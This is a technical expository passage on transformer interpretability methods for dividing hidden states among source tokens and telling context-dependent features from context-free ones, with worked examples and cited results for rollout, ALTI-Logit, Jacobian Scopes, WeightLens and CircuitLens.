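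Mazaheri came closer to tracing the information's route by transplanting activations between prompts with passages in different languages. In the 64-layer Qwen3.6-27B, information about the passage's language reached the final position mainly around layer 39, where a transplant moved at least 17 times as much of it as at any layer below the middle range. Attention carried it there, because transplanting only the attention output at layer 39 had 85% of the effect of transplanting the whole state. But the experiment did not show which words in the passage attention had taken it from. The lens ranking was also a poor guide to importance. Three components shifted the ranking by amounts within 12% of one another, while their effects on the answer differed by a factor of 7.4.

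To identify the source tokens, one has to return to the sum from which attention built the state, and divide it.

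## Dividing a state among the tokens that fed it

An attention head's output at token t is a sum with one term for each source token. The term for source s, a(t, s) · W_OV x(s), is that source's contribution through the head. Its contribution through an attention layer is the sum of its terms across all heads. Each term also depends on W_OV x(s), so the attention weight a(t, s) alone doesn't determine the contribution.

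### The most attended token can contribute the least

Suppose a head at "bank" in "The crew rowed to the bank" attends to only three words, and its vectors have two numbers each.

| Source | Attention weight | W_OV x(s) | Contribution | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.6 | (0.2, 0) | (0.12, 0) | 0.12 |
| crew | 0.1 | (6, −8) | (0.6, −0.8) | 1.0 |
| rowed | 0.3 | (3, 4) | (0.9, 1.2) | 1.5 |

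The three contributions add up to (1.62, 0.4). "The" receives most of the attention but contributes almost nothing. "Crew" contributes about eight times as much as "The", although it receives a sixth as much attention.

A contribution's effect depends on what reads it, as well as on its length. If a later feature reads only the second number, it receives 0 from "The", −0.8 from "crew" and 1.2 from "rowed", for a total of 0.4. "Rowed" supplies three times the total, and "crew" cancels two thirds of that. For a feature that reads only the first number, the contributions of "crew" and "rowed" have the same sign. We can therefore give each word a signed contribution, with the contributions adding up to a total, only after choosing the quantity they contribute to.

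### A position is not its word

Each term measures the contribution of a position, which can include information from earlier words. If an earlier head has moved information about "crew" to "rowed", and the head at "bank" copies it from there, the contribution is attributed to "rowed". A position's contribution is the same as its word's only in the first layer, where no earlier head has moved information between positions.

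*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) uses gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to each hidden state, and finds strong mixing from layer three onwards. The word at a position is usually still the largest single contributor to the state there, but not always. Even when another word contributes more, the original word can often be recovered from the state. So a word can be easy to identify from a state that doesn't consist mostly of that word.

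Any method that divides a state among words must account for this mixing, either by tracing contributions back layer by layer or by relating the state directly to the input embeddings.

### Attention rollout

Attention rollout follows the layers back using attention weights alone. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the attention weights over the heads in each layer, which gives a matrix W_att with one row for each destination. The residual stream also carries each state forward unchanged, and they represent this by mixing in the identity matrix I:

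A = 0.5 · W_att + 0.5 · I

rollout up to layer ℓ = A_ℓ · A_(ℓ−1) · … · A_1

Multiplying the matrices sums the contributions of every path from a word to a later state. Suppose "bank" attends to "rowed" with weight 0.3 in layer 2, and "rowed" attended to "crew" with weight 0.4 in layer 1. With each weight halved to account for the residual connection, this path contributes 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 of "crew" to the state at "bank". A related method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from each word, so each path is limited by its smallest weight.

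Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and attention flow on a six-layer transformer that they had trained to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the answer depends on "key". To estimate how much each word mattered, they replaced the words one at a time with a placeholder and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. The rank correlation with these scores was 0.29 for attention weights in the last layer, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for attention flow, where 1 would mean the same ranking.

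That is a large improvement on the last layer's weights, but on this task the raw weights in the first layer, where positions still correspond to words, did nearly as well, scoring 0.69. The methods also did little for DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model, on a sentiment task. There, the last-layer scores against input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

In all these models, each token could attend to every other. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in models that attend only backwards, as most language models do, rollout and flow will favour the earliest tokens, because every later token can draw on them. They recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to. *AtMan* (2023) reports poor results for rollout on generative models. On a question-answering dataset, rollout found the relevant text with a mean average precision of 23.1,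 against 73.7 for a method that changes the attention and measures the effect on the output. On images, much of the rollout score fell on the last two patches, possibly because of the backward-only attention.

Rollout addresses the mixing of words, but it treats an attention weight as the proportion of information transferred. In the table above, it would give "The" the largest share. It also fixes the residual stream's share at one half in every layer and leaves out the MLPs' effects. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore describes rollout as showing how information propagates through attention, not how the hidden states develop.

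### The length of the weighted value vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the whole term, ‖a(t, s) · W_OV x(s)‖, which corrects for sources with short vectors. They applied it to BERT, an encoder model with 12 layers of 12 heads, on 992 Wikipedia passages.

Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads attend heavily to a separator token that marks the end of a passage, yet changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions. One proposed explanation was that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to read. The lengths of the transformed vectors support this explanation. For separators, attention weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the heads that attended most to the separator tended to copy the least from it. The correlation was −0.25 for commas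 and full stops, and only −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

BERT also appears to reduce the influence of common words by shortening their vectors rather than by attending to them less. A word's frequency rank, which is higher for rarer words, correlated at 0.75 with the length of its transformed vector but at only 0.06 with its attention weight.

This measure covers one layer at a time and assigns credit to positions, so on its own it does not account for mixing. It also ignores direction, so "crew" and "rowed" have similar lengths in the example even though they push the second number in opposite directions.

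### ALTI-Logit: why this word and not that one?

To give contributions a direction, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, measure them along the output vector of a chosen word. If u_w is the column of the unembedding that produces the logit of word w, then position j's update to that logit in one layer is

update(j) = u_w · (contribution of position j, summed over heads)

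The measure can also contrast two words, because subtracting the updates for one from those for the other leaves only what favours one over the other. After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 small gives "has" a logit 3.1 higher than "have". Many earlier words may make a verb more likely, whatever its form, but that effect largely cancels in the subtraction. Here the contrast credits "report", which determines the verb's form.

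These updates still belong to positions. To assign them to words, Ferrando and colleagues combine them with ALTI, an earlier method that works like rollout but uses estimated contributions in place of attention weights. ALTI gives m(j, s), the share of the state at position j that comes from word s. The credit for word s is update(j) × m(j, s), summed over positions and layers. In their illustration, the states at two positions add 10 and 4 logits to the next word, "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first state and a quarter of the second, so it is credited with 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 logits.

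Ferrando and colleagues tested the method on sentences where a grammatical rule identifies the word that should determine the prediction. The score is the average of 1/rank for that word, so it is 1 if the word always ranks first. The table gives some of the results for GPT-2 small.

| Choice the model makes | Average distance to the deciding word, in tokens | ALTI-Logit | Same updates without tracing back | Erasing each token | Gradient norm | Random |
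|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "these children" or "these child" | 1 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Verb form, short distance | 3.9 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Verb form, long distance | 16.4 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| "also" or "ever" after "Even Danielle" | 3.2 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

Tracing credit back to words helped when the deciding word was further away and hurt when it was adjacent, as one would expect if distant information tends to reach the destination through intermediate positions. But on the choice between "also" and "ever", ALTI-Logit did worse than a random ranking, while the gradient did well.

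Checking token contributions against grammar is an indirect test, because a model can choose the right verb while relying on an irrelevant word. Ferrando and colleagues also compared correct and incorrect predictions in a larger model, GPT-2 XL. When the word that determines the correct option contributed little to the difference in logits, the model was considerably more likely to choose the ungrammatical option. This links the measure to the model's behaviour as well as to grammar.

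Another test used translation, with 508 sentence pairs in which people had marked which German word corresponds to which English one. Matching each English word to the German word with the largest attention weight gave an error rate of 48.6%. Using vector lengths instead lowered it to 41.4%, and using updates to the English word's logit lowered it to 26.0%. On a multilingual model, the error rate was 96.4% with attention weights and 27.3% with logit updates.

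The method keeps the logits that MLPs add in a separate term instead of dividing them among the words. If an MLP at "bank" combines "bank" with "rowed" and then promotes "river", the method credits the MLP for "river".

### Jacobian Scopes

Gradient methods avoid the layer-by-layer accounting. They measure how the final result responds to a small change in a word's embedding, before any mixing has taken place, and the derivative includes every route by which the change reaches the output. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, define the influence of token s as

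influence(s) = ‖vᵀ J_s‖, where J_s = ∂y / ∂x_s

Here x_s is the token's embedding, y is the final state at the last position after normalisation, and v is a direction the researcher chooses. The influence is the largest shift along v that a small, fixed-size change to the embedding can cause. J_s is specific to a single prompt, unlike the Jacobian lens's matrices, which are averaged over many texts. One backward pass gives the influence of every token.

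There are three versions, which differ in v:

- Semantic Scope uses the unembedding vector of one word, so it measures influence on that word's logit. In one example on LLaMA-3.2 1B, it traced the prediction that a person is "liberal" to "Columbia", and the prediction "conservative" to "the South".
- Fisher Scope measures influence on the whole predicted distribution p. It uses the leading eigenvector of F = W_Uᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) W_U, which is the direction in which a small shift of the final state changes p the most. It suits translation, where several next words may be acceptable.
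- Temperature Scope uses the direction of y itself. Lengthening y scales up all the logits and so sharpens the distribution, which makes this a measure of influence on the model's confidence.

Fisher Scope takes this indirect route because a plain gradient would be zero for every token. The KL divergence, the usual measure of how far a distribution has moved, is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise, so it starts at its minimum, where its gradient is zero. The matrix F describes how the divergence curves away from that minimum.

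In a forecasting test, Temperature Scope showed how LLaMA-3.2 used earlier numbers in a series. In a series from a chaotic system with recurring patterns, the influential stretches resembled the one just before the forecast began. For a random walk, which has no such patterns, the influence shifted towards recent numbers.

Liu and colleagues also ran a removal test on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They set the embeddings of the most influential 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens to zero and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct word. The texts were 1,000 stories whose last word requires wide context to predict and 1,000 German–English translations. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the best Scope significantly beat the better of two established gradient methods. One comparison was inconclusive, and in the other, Gemma-3 4B on translation, the gradient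 method clearly did better.

Most of the gains were small. On the stories with LLaMA-3.2 1B, the average fall was 1.32 for Fisher Scope, 1.28 for the best older method and 0.26 for random tokens. The comparison also slightly favours the Scopes, because it uses the best of three Scopes but the best of only two older methods, chosen on the same results. When Liu and colleagues replaced tokens with padding instead of zeros, a Scope came first or tied for first in all 12 combinations. Fisher and Temperature Scope did well even though neither uses the correct word, which suggests that the tokens that change the whole distribution are mostly the ones its likely words depend on.

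Influence, however, measures sensitivity rather than contribution, and the influences do not add up to the output. The difference matters when nearly all of a head's attention is on one token. In the text about Mr Dursley, the induction head attends to "urs" because of the first "D". The gradient includes this effect, which a calculation with frozen attention leaves out. But the rate at which an attention weight a responds to its own score is a(1 − a), which is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99. As the weight on "urs" approaches 1, the gradient through this route therefore shrinks towards zero, even though replacing the "D" would still redirect the head.

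### An exact linear map for one prompt

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, modifies the Jacobian so that multiplying it by the embeddings reproduces the model's output. An ordinary Jacobian does not do this, because the network isn't linear. In many current models, each nonlinear step can be written as A(x) · x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input x. Golden runs the model, holds every A(x) at its value from that run, and differentiates only the remaining x. Like the frozen-attention thought experiment, this turns the attention weights and normalisation factors into constants. In gated MLPs, which multiply two signals together, it holds one of the two constant.

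The result, which Golden calls the detached Jacobian, has one matrix J⁺_s per input token, and the final state is their sum:

y = Σ J⁺_s x_s

Each term is one word's contribution to the final state, and the terms add up to the whole state. On models up to Qwen 3 14B, the relative error of this sum was below 10⁻¹³ in double precision. An earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), reports an error of about 10⁻⁶ in single precision. The error is much smaller at higher precision, so it comes from rounding. Because the sum starts from the embeddings, each contribution belongs to a word rather than a position, however much the intermediate states have mixed.

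The matrices can also show what a word contributed. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden split each matrix into its strongest input and output directions and translated them into words. The input directions gave words including "bridge" and "Marin", and the output directions gave words including "most" and "first", which are plausible continuations.

The map applies only to the exact prompt that produced it. Computing a full map for eight tokens takes about 10 seconds on a 3-billion-parameter model.

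An exact division also need not be unique. Suppose a gated MLP multiplies a gate of 3, which depends only on "rowed", by a value of 4, which depends only on "bank". Golden freezes the gate, so all 12 units go to "bank". Freezing the value and keeping the gate linear would instead give all 12 to "rowed", and the total would be just as exact. The even split used in the R-lens would give each word 6. The small error shows that the terms add up to the output, but choosing between these divisions requires some other reason. Because the attention weights are held constant, a word that mattered only by directing attention, such as the first "D", again receives almost no credit.

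### When summed attention approximates the Jacobian

Given all these corrections, one might expect plain attention to be a poor guide to influence. In October 2026, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, found that it does moderately well once one adds it up over a whole document. Their per-token marginal attention multiplies each attention weight by the length of what the head writes from that source, then sums over every head, layer and destination:

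marginal attention(s) ∝ Σ over heads and destinations of a(t, s) · ‖W_OV x(s)‖

They compared this with the size of the Jacobian from each token's embedding to the logits at all later positions. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, over 85 documents, the two had an average rank correlation of 0.635 after controlling for position in the text. Leaving out the vector lengths lowered it to 0.534, so the correction Kobayashi and colleagues proposed helps here too. Comparing profiles from two different documents gave a correlation close to zero.

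Maiorca and colleagues explain the match using a single attention layer with fixed weights. One head's part of the Jacobian is then a(t, s) · W_OV, and applying it to x(s) gives the vector whose length enters the marginal attention sum. For the totals to agree, the heads must not systematically cancel one another, because marginal attention adds up lengths while the Jacobian adds the matrices first. The source states must also not point in directions to which W_OV responds unusually strongly or weakly. Maiorca and colleagues checked for cancellation in four trained models and found that the heads' combined effect was at most 17% smaller than it would be if they wrote in unrelated directions.

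With several layers, the Jacobian also contains paths through intermediate positions. Marginal attention leaves these out because it treats each position as its word. The omission matters little if the longer paths spread evenly over the tokens. They can't spread exactly evenly, since early tokens have more successors than late ones, but Maiorca and colleagues suggest that the unevenness mostly follows position, and their comparison removes the effect of position. This part of the argument is heuristic.

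Maiorca and colleagues also measured influence in four Mamba models, which have no attention, and compared it with the average attention profile of 67 other models. The correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.47, compared with 0.50 for the influence in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Much of the agreement therefore seems to come from the text, in which some words matter to any good predictor, so the correlation between attention and influence does not show that attention reveals the route. A profile summed over all destinations can identify those words, but not which of them shaped the state at "bank".

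## Features that depend on context and features that do not

Some features are active on certain tokens regardless of what comes before them, so a list of those tokens describes the features well enough. Others are active on a token only after certain earlier words, and explaining these requires a circuit lens. Researchers can partly tell the two kinds apart by reading the model's weights.

### Testing a token on its own

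The simplest test of context dependence is to run the model on one token with nothing before it. If a feature is active at "bank" in "they rowed to the bank" but inactive at "bank" alone, its activation depends on the earlier words.

If the feature is active at the lone "bank", the earlier words aren't needed to activate it, but they may still affect how active it is. The feature might become inactive after "rowed" or far more active after "paid the money into the", and a single run cannot rule this out.

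A lone token is also in the first position, which is unusual because it can attend only to itself. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) found that the state at this position develops independently of the rest of the text, and that certain later heads use it as a default. So a feature may be inactive on a lone token because of the token's position rather than the missing words. Putting a fixed start marker first avoids this, but the token then has the marker as context.

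### The fixed part of a feature's effect

With tens of thousands of tokens and features, testing every pair is expensive. Transcoders offer a shortcut, because they show which tokens are worth testing. Because the state x(t) is a sum, the input to a transcoder feature j splits into separate terms once transcoders replace the earlier MLPs:

eⱼ · x(t) = eⱼ · embedding(t) + Σ zᵢ(t) × (dᵢ · eⱼ) + contributions from attention + a constant

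Here eⱼ is feature j's encoder vector, and zᵢ and dᵢ are the activation and decoder vector of an earlier feature i. Dunefsky and colleagues call zᵢ(t) the input-dependent part of the link between the two features and dᵢ · eⱼ, which is the same for every prompt, the input-invariant part. Normalisation rescales all the terms alike.

Dunefsky and colleagues show why the fixed part is useful with a hypothetical example in which an intervention on one text reveals that a feature for Polish surnames helped activate a later feature. We still wouldn't know whether English surnames would have done the same, or whether the later feature always follows the Polish one. The fixed products show how strongly every earlier feature influences the later one, and computing them requires no text.

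We can read the first term the same way. Multiplying eⱼ by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary ranks the tokens by how strongly they contribute to the feature directly. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top-ranked tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to Polish and similar surnames.

Feature j can depend on context even when the product is fixed. Context can enter through the attention terms and through zᵢ(t), because feature i may itself depend on earlier words. A large product may have no effect in practice if the two features are never active on the same token. Ameisen and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to links between features that are often active together. Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that the corrected weights depend on the choice of texts.

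The products also describe the transcoder, which only approximates the model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features are near-copies of single MLP neurons. In the late layers of models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, these copies account for 58% to 83% of feature activations. The remaining features match the MLP's response to small changes less closely, so their weights are weaker evidence about the model.

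### WeightLens

WeightLens, which Golimblevskaia and colleagues published together with CircuitLens, turns the fixed products into descriptions. It works through the layers from first to last and treats each feature as follows.

1. It multiplies the feature's encoder vector by every token embedding, which scores each token as a possible cause. It also multiplies the decoder vector by the unembedding, which scores each token as a possible output.
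2. It keeps only outliers. A token must score at least 4 standard deviations above the mean in GPT-2, or 4.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.
3. It computes the products dᵢ · eⱼ with all features in earlier layers, keeps those more than 3 standard deviations above the mean, and adds the tokens from their descriptions to the candidates.
4. It runs the model on each candidate token alone and discards those that leave the feature inactive. It then merges different forms of the same word.

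The output tokens from the first step are an optional addition to the description, since the lone-token run cannot check them.

The last step is necessary because the thresholds let through a lot of noise. If the products followed a bell curve, about 22 of the 16,384 features in each earlier layer of Gemma's transcoders would pass the threshold of 3 by chance. For example, the strongest links for a layer 21 feature that responds to insects living on plants included a feature for questions and FAQ pages. Without this step, such errors would end up in the descriptions of later features.

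Inheritance helps when a feature's direct links to the vocabulary are uninformative. One feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B is active on forms of the word "all", but the tokens with the strongest direct links to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. It also has a very strong link to a feature in layer 18, whose own top tokens are "All", "all" and "ALL". This link matters in practice, since in an attribution graph for the prompt "The team completed all", the layer-18 feature contributed 8.03 units to the layer-20 feature, almost as much as the 8.91 from the embedding of "all".

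Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared the descriptions with those from an older method, in which a language model describes a feature from 15 of the texts that activate it most. They evaluated about 250 features per layer. Clarity measures how strongly the feature responds to new texts that a language model writes from the description. Purity measures how exclusively the feature activates on texts that fit the description. The table gives average scores for Gemma-2-2B, and 1 is the best score.

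| Layer | Clarity, WeightLens | Clarity, older method | Purity, WeightLens | Purity, older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 21 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

WeightLens scores higher on clarity and lower on purity in every layer shown. The tokens it lists tend to activate the feature, but the feature is often active on other things, some of which may depend on context.

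### How many features pass

WeightLens found at least one valid token for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. These percentages only approximate the shares of context-independent features, because a feature with a valid token may also respond to context, and one without may still be active on a lone token that the weights did not suggest.

The share of features that pass falls in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama and partly recovers later, but GPT-2 has no such dip. In Gemma's layer 12, few features pass, and most respond to very specific patterns in context. By layer 21, many features link a token to a likely continuation, such as "for" after "apologize".

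Golimblevskaia and colleagues think the likely cause is rotary position embeddings, which Gemma and Llama use and GPT-2 does not. These rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, which adds a nonlinearity. This explanation seems incomplete. A token with nothing before it has an attention weight of 1 on itself whatever its score, so the rotation has no direct effect on the validation run. Both models also use rotation in the later layers, where the share recovers. Rotation could still matter indirectly if it leads models to learn more context-dependent features in training, but a comparison of three models that differ in many other ways cannot show whether it does.

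The dip itself shows up under a different measure. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) calculated what share of each feature's total activation came from its 30 most activating tokens. In Gemma-3-4B, this share was lower in the middle layers than in the early or late ones.

Any overall percentage of context-free features depends heavily on how "context-free" is defined. Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and judged 6 of them context-free, meaning that the feature seemed to respond to one token regardless of its surroundings. They judged 16 of the 38 SAE features with a clear pattern to be context-free.

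Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, used a stricter standard for single-token features. One word, in any of its forms, had to account for at least 60% of a feature's top 20 activations, the highest activation had to exceed the second by a clear margin, and the word had to be complete, not a fragment. In GPT-2 small, 364 of the 294,912 SAE features across all layers qualified (about 0.1%), and 91% of those were in the first layer. Allowing fragments raises the number to 4,227.

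The number of single-token features found also depends on the detection method. On SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, the same test found almost none, because converting the SAEs had changed the distribution of their activations. Cho and colleagues found 2,872 when they instead compared decoder vectors with token embeddings.

### Positional patterns in GPT-2's first layer

WeightLens only describes what a feature does with a token on its own. But the weights also encode what each attention head tends to attend to, so some kinds of context dependence can be read from them. This is easiest in the first layer of GPT-2, where each state is a token embedding plus a position embedding.

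Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, substituted this sum into the formula for an attention score and expanded it into six terms. One term compares the two tokens, another compares their positions, and two compare a token with a position. Of the remaining two, one depends only on the source's token and the other only on its position.

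The token comparison shows which heads join word fragments. For the fragment "iens", Kamoda and colleagues scored all 50,257 vocabulary tokens as possible sources. In head 7, " sap" ranked first and "Al" second, forming "sapiens" and "Aliens". Across the vocabulary, this head's scores picked out frequent two-token sequences with an accuracy of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. The two terms that depend only on position favour nearby tokens. A feature for "sapiens" can therefore depend on context in a way that we can see in the weights without running any text.

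Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, uses a similar split for heads that spread their attention widely. Softmax exponentiates each score, and the exponential of a sum is a product, so position and content become two factors:

a(t, s) = p(s) · c(s) / D, where D = Σ p(k) · c(k) over all source positions k

The positional pattern p(s) is the attention that position s would receive if every token were the same. The factor c(s) depends on the token at s. Both factors also depend on the destination, which Gibson fixes as the word "the" halfway through the longest text the model accepts. Normalisation mixes position and content slightly, so the split is approximate, typically misplacing only about 5% of a head's attention.

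Some first-layer heads attend mainly to the last few tokens, and others attend almost evenly to the whole text. Six of the twelve, none of them narrowly focused like head 7, share an attention pattern that decays slowly, over about 50 tokens. Together, these six heads write a weighted average of the recent words into the state. This average can show that a text is about astronomy or in British English, but it contains little information about word order.

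### One calibration text instead of a corpus

The denominator D is an obstacle to reading these heads from weights alone, because it depends on every token in the text. Gibson's solution relies on averaging. If the tokens were independent draws from one distribution, the variance of D would be approximately

Var(D) = Σ p(k)² × Var(c)

For a head that divides its attention evenly among 50 tokens, the squared attention weights sum to 1/50, so D varies about a seventh as much as c does for a single token. Tokens in real text are not independent, but Gibson measured D on 1,000 web texts and found it stayed moderately close to a central value for all six heads.

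Gibson therefore runs the model on one calibration text, records D for each of the six heads, and treats these values as constants. Each word in the vocabulary then has a fixed contribution to each first-layer neuron through the six heads. For any other text, the neuron's input from context is approximately

Σ p(s) × contribution(word at s)

Gibson finds context-sensitive neurons by keeping those for which at least 20 words have a large contribution. This leaves more than a hundred neurons, and Gibson then looks at their highest- and lowest-scoring words. For neuron 704, "UK", "favour", "centre" and "programme" score high, while "color", "center", "Texas" and "gotten" score low, so the neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. It was inactive on the calibration text, so searching that text for strong activations would have missed it.

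On 1,000 web texts, the approximation had a median correlation of 0.95 with the six heads' true combined contribution and left 14% of the variance unexplained. This is accurate enough to work out what a neuron broadly responds to. It is less informative about the neuron's full activation, which also depends on the current word and the other six heads.

The method is least reliable on texts with an unusual proportion of common words such as "the" and "of", because several heads weight these words differently. For example, it consistently underestimates the input to a neuron for religious texts when run on the Bible. Program code also produces unusual values of D, though Gibson suggests calibrating on code when studying code.

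A larger limitation is that this analysis covers only the first layer of a small model that adds position embeddings to its states. In later layers, each state already mixes information from several words. Rotary embeddings complicate the analysis even in the first layer, because which of two words a head attends to more can change with their positions. In principle, a head could attend more to one word at even positions and more to the other at odd ones, so no single positional pattern would describe it.

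For rotary models, Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, offers a coarser measure. Let G(Δ) be the matrix that produces a head's scores for two tokens Δ positions apart, and G(0) the same matrix without rotation. The measure is

ρ = mean of ‖G(Δ) − G(0)‖² / ‖G(0)‖², over Δ = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on

If ρ is zero, the head's scores cannot depend on distance at any of the sampled values. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with a low ρ tended to behave more like induction heads, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. This makes sense because an induction head matches content wherever it occurs. But ρ measures only a head's capacity to use position, so a head with a high ρ may still ignore position on a given text. Unlike Gibson's pattern, ρ also does not show which positions a head favors.

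### Active on a lone token, but with another meaning in context

A feature can pass the lone-token test even if its most interesting behavior depends on context. One feature in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B is active on the word "receptor" alone, and many of the texts that strongly activate it contain that word. But it also responds to Python code that draws graphs with the matplotlib library. The feature has a strong link in the weights from an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted", which is a clue to this second use. Neither word alone activates the layer-3 feature, so WeightLens discards them and describes the feature only by "receptor". The description is correct but leaves out the behavior that depends on context. Golimblevskaia and colleagues give omissions like this as a reason for the low purity scores.

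The opposite mistake is to give a feature a contextual meaning when a few words are enough to activate it. Ma and colleagues checked for this mistake in features thought to represent reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 SAE features whose activation best separated worked-out reasoning from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating words or phrases into ordinary text, sometimes with the words that usually come before them. Between 45% and 90% of the features became noticeably more active.

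Insertion complements the lone-token test because it changes the context instead of removing it. A feature that is active on "wait" alone but inactive in most ordinary prose would pass the lone-token test and fail the insertion test. Insertion can also activate a feature through a short phrase, so a positive result does not always mean a single token was enough.

Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the features that insertion had not activated. For each feature, a language model wrote texts that contained no reasoning but were meant to activate it, and paraphrased reasoning texts to make it inactive. By their criteria, none of the 248 tracked reasoning itself. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down", and others to the formal tone of textbook explanations. These features depend on the style of the context rather than its logic. The standard was strict, since a feature had to survive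 repeated attempts to find exceptions, and the result does not rule out reasoning spread over many features.

Sometimes a single label is accurate but covers several contextual causes. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) studied neurons in late layers that each promote one next word. In GPT-2 Large, a neuron that promotes "number" receives strong input from one attention head in phrases about rankings, such as "peaked at number one", and from another in phrases such as "passport number". Such clear cases were not typical. When GPT-4 used written explanations of the heads to predict when they would be active on new prompts, it scored 0.575 on average, where guessing would give about 0.5.

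The "number" neuron's weights are the same in both kinds of phrase, so finding out which use triggered a particular activation requires tracing it back through the attention heads to the earlier words, as CircuitLens does.

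## CircuitLens: finding the context that activates a feature

GPT-2 small has a feature that responds to semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". The semicolon is the activating token, the token at which the feature is active. Most semicolons are not in citations, so the feature also depends on the surname, year and opening bracket that come before the semicolon. Attention heads carry information from these source tokens to the semicolon.

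CircuitLens is a method for finding which tokens in the context activate a feature. Golimblevskaia and colleagues presented it at ICLR 2026 together with WeightLens, which covers features that respond to a token on its own.

### Why highlighted activations are not enough

Researchers usually name a feature by giving a language model texts in which the feature is active, with the activation marked on each token. The model then looks for what the marked tokens have in common. For the citation feature, the marked tokens are semicolons. The model also has the surrounding text, but the marks don't show which of those words contributed to the activation, so it has to guess. Golimblevskaia and colleagues report that such guesses are often vague, for example "variety of words on variety of topics".

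The relevant words may also be far away. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduce *ADAG*, a method for describing circuits automatically. They use "locality bias" to mean the assumption that the token where a feature is active is enough to describe it. They tested this assumption on 128 random MLP neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each neuron, they took the 20 passages that activated it most, each up to 128 tokens long, and divided the activation among the input tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers, and explained it less well as the layers went on.

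This result is for neurons, not transcoder features. It also excludes the marker at the start of the text, which received most of the attribution in later layers. Arora and colleagues suspect that heads attend to the marker by default, so including it would have helped little in identifying which words mattered.

### Scoring source tokens against one feature

CircuitLens uses the contribution formula from Dunefsky and colleagues, a(t, s) × (eⱼ · W_OV x(s)), where eⱼ is the feature's encoder vector and x(s) is the state at the source token. Moving the matrix to the other side of the dot product gives

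contribution of source s = a(t, s) × ((W_OVᵀ eⱼ) · x(s))

Both forms give the same number, but the second is easier to interpret. The vector W_OVᵀ eⱼ is the feature's encoder vector passed back through the head, which is the direction in a source state that activates the feature after the head copies it. This vector depends only on the weights, so a researcher can compute it once per feature and head, then compare it with the source states of any text.

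In the sentence "The crew rowed to the bank", the three source tokens had transformed vectors W_OV x(s) of (0.2, 0), (6, −8) and (3, 4). Suppose a feature at "bank" has the encoder vector (0.6, −0.8).

| Source | Attention weight | Length of contribution | Contribution to the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.07 |
| crew | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 × 10 = 1.00 |
| rowed | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 × (−1.4) = −0.42 |

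"Crew" receives the least attention but contributes the most to this feature. "Rowed" contributes the longest vector, but that vector points away from the encoder vector, which makes the feature less active. For another feature with the encoder vector (0.6, 0.8), "rowed" contributes 1.5 and "crew" −0.28. Different words can therefore activate two features at the same token, even when both features read from the same head.

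Dunefsky and colleagues tested the formula in blind case studies, in which they tried to work out what a feature responds to without reading any text that activates it. For the citation feature, they knew only that it had an activation of 11.91 at token 37 of some passage. Much of this activation came from token 37 itself, and tokens 31, 35 and 36 contributed through attention heads. To identify the tokens, they looked at which earlier features were active there and which vocabulary entries those features respond to. This suggested an opening bracket at 31, a surname at 35, a year at 36 and a semicolon at 37.

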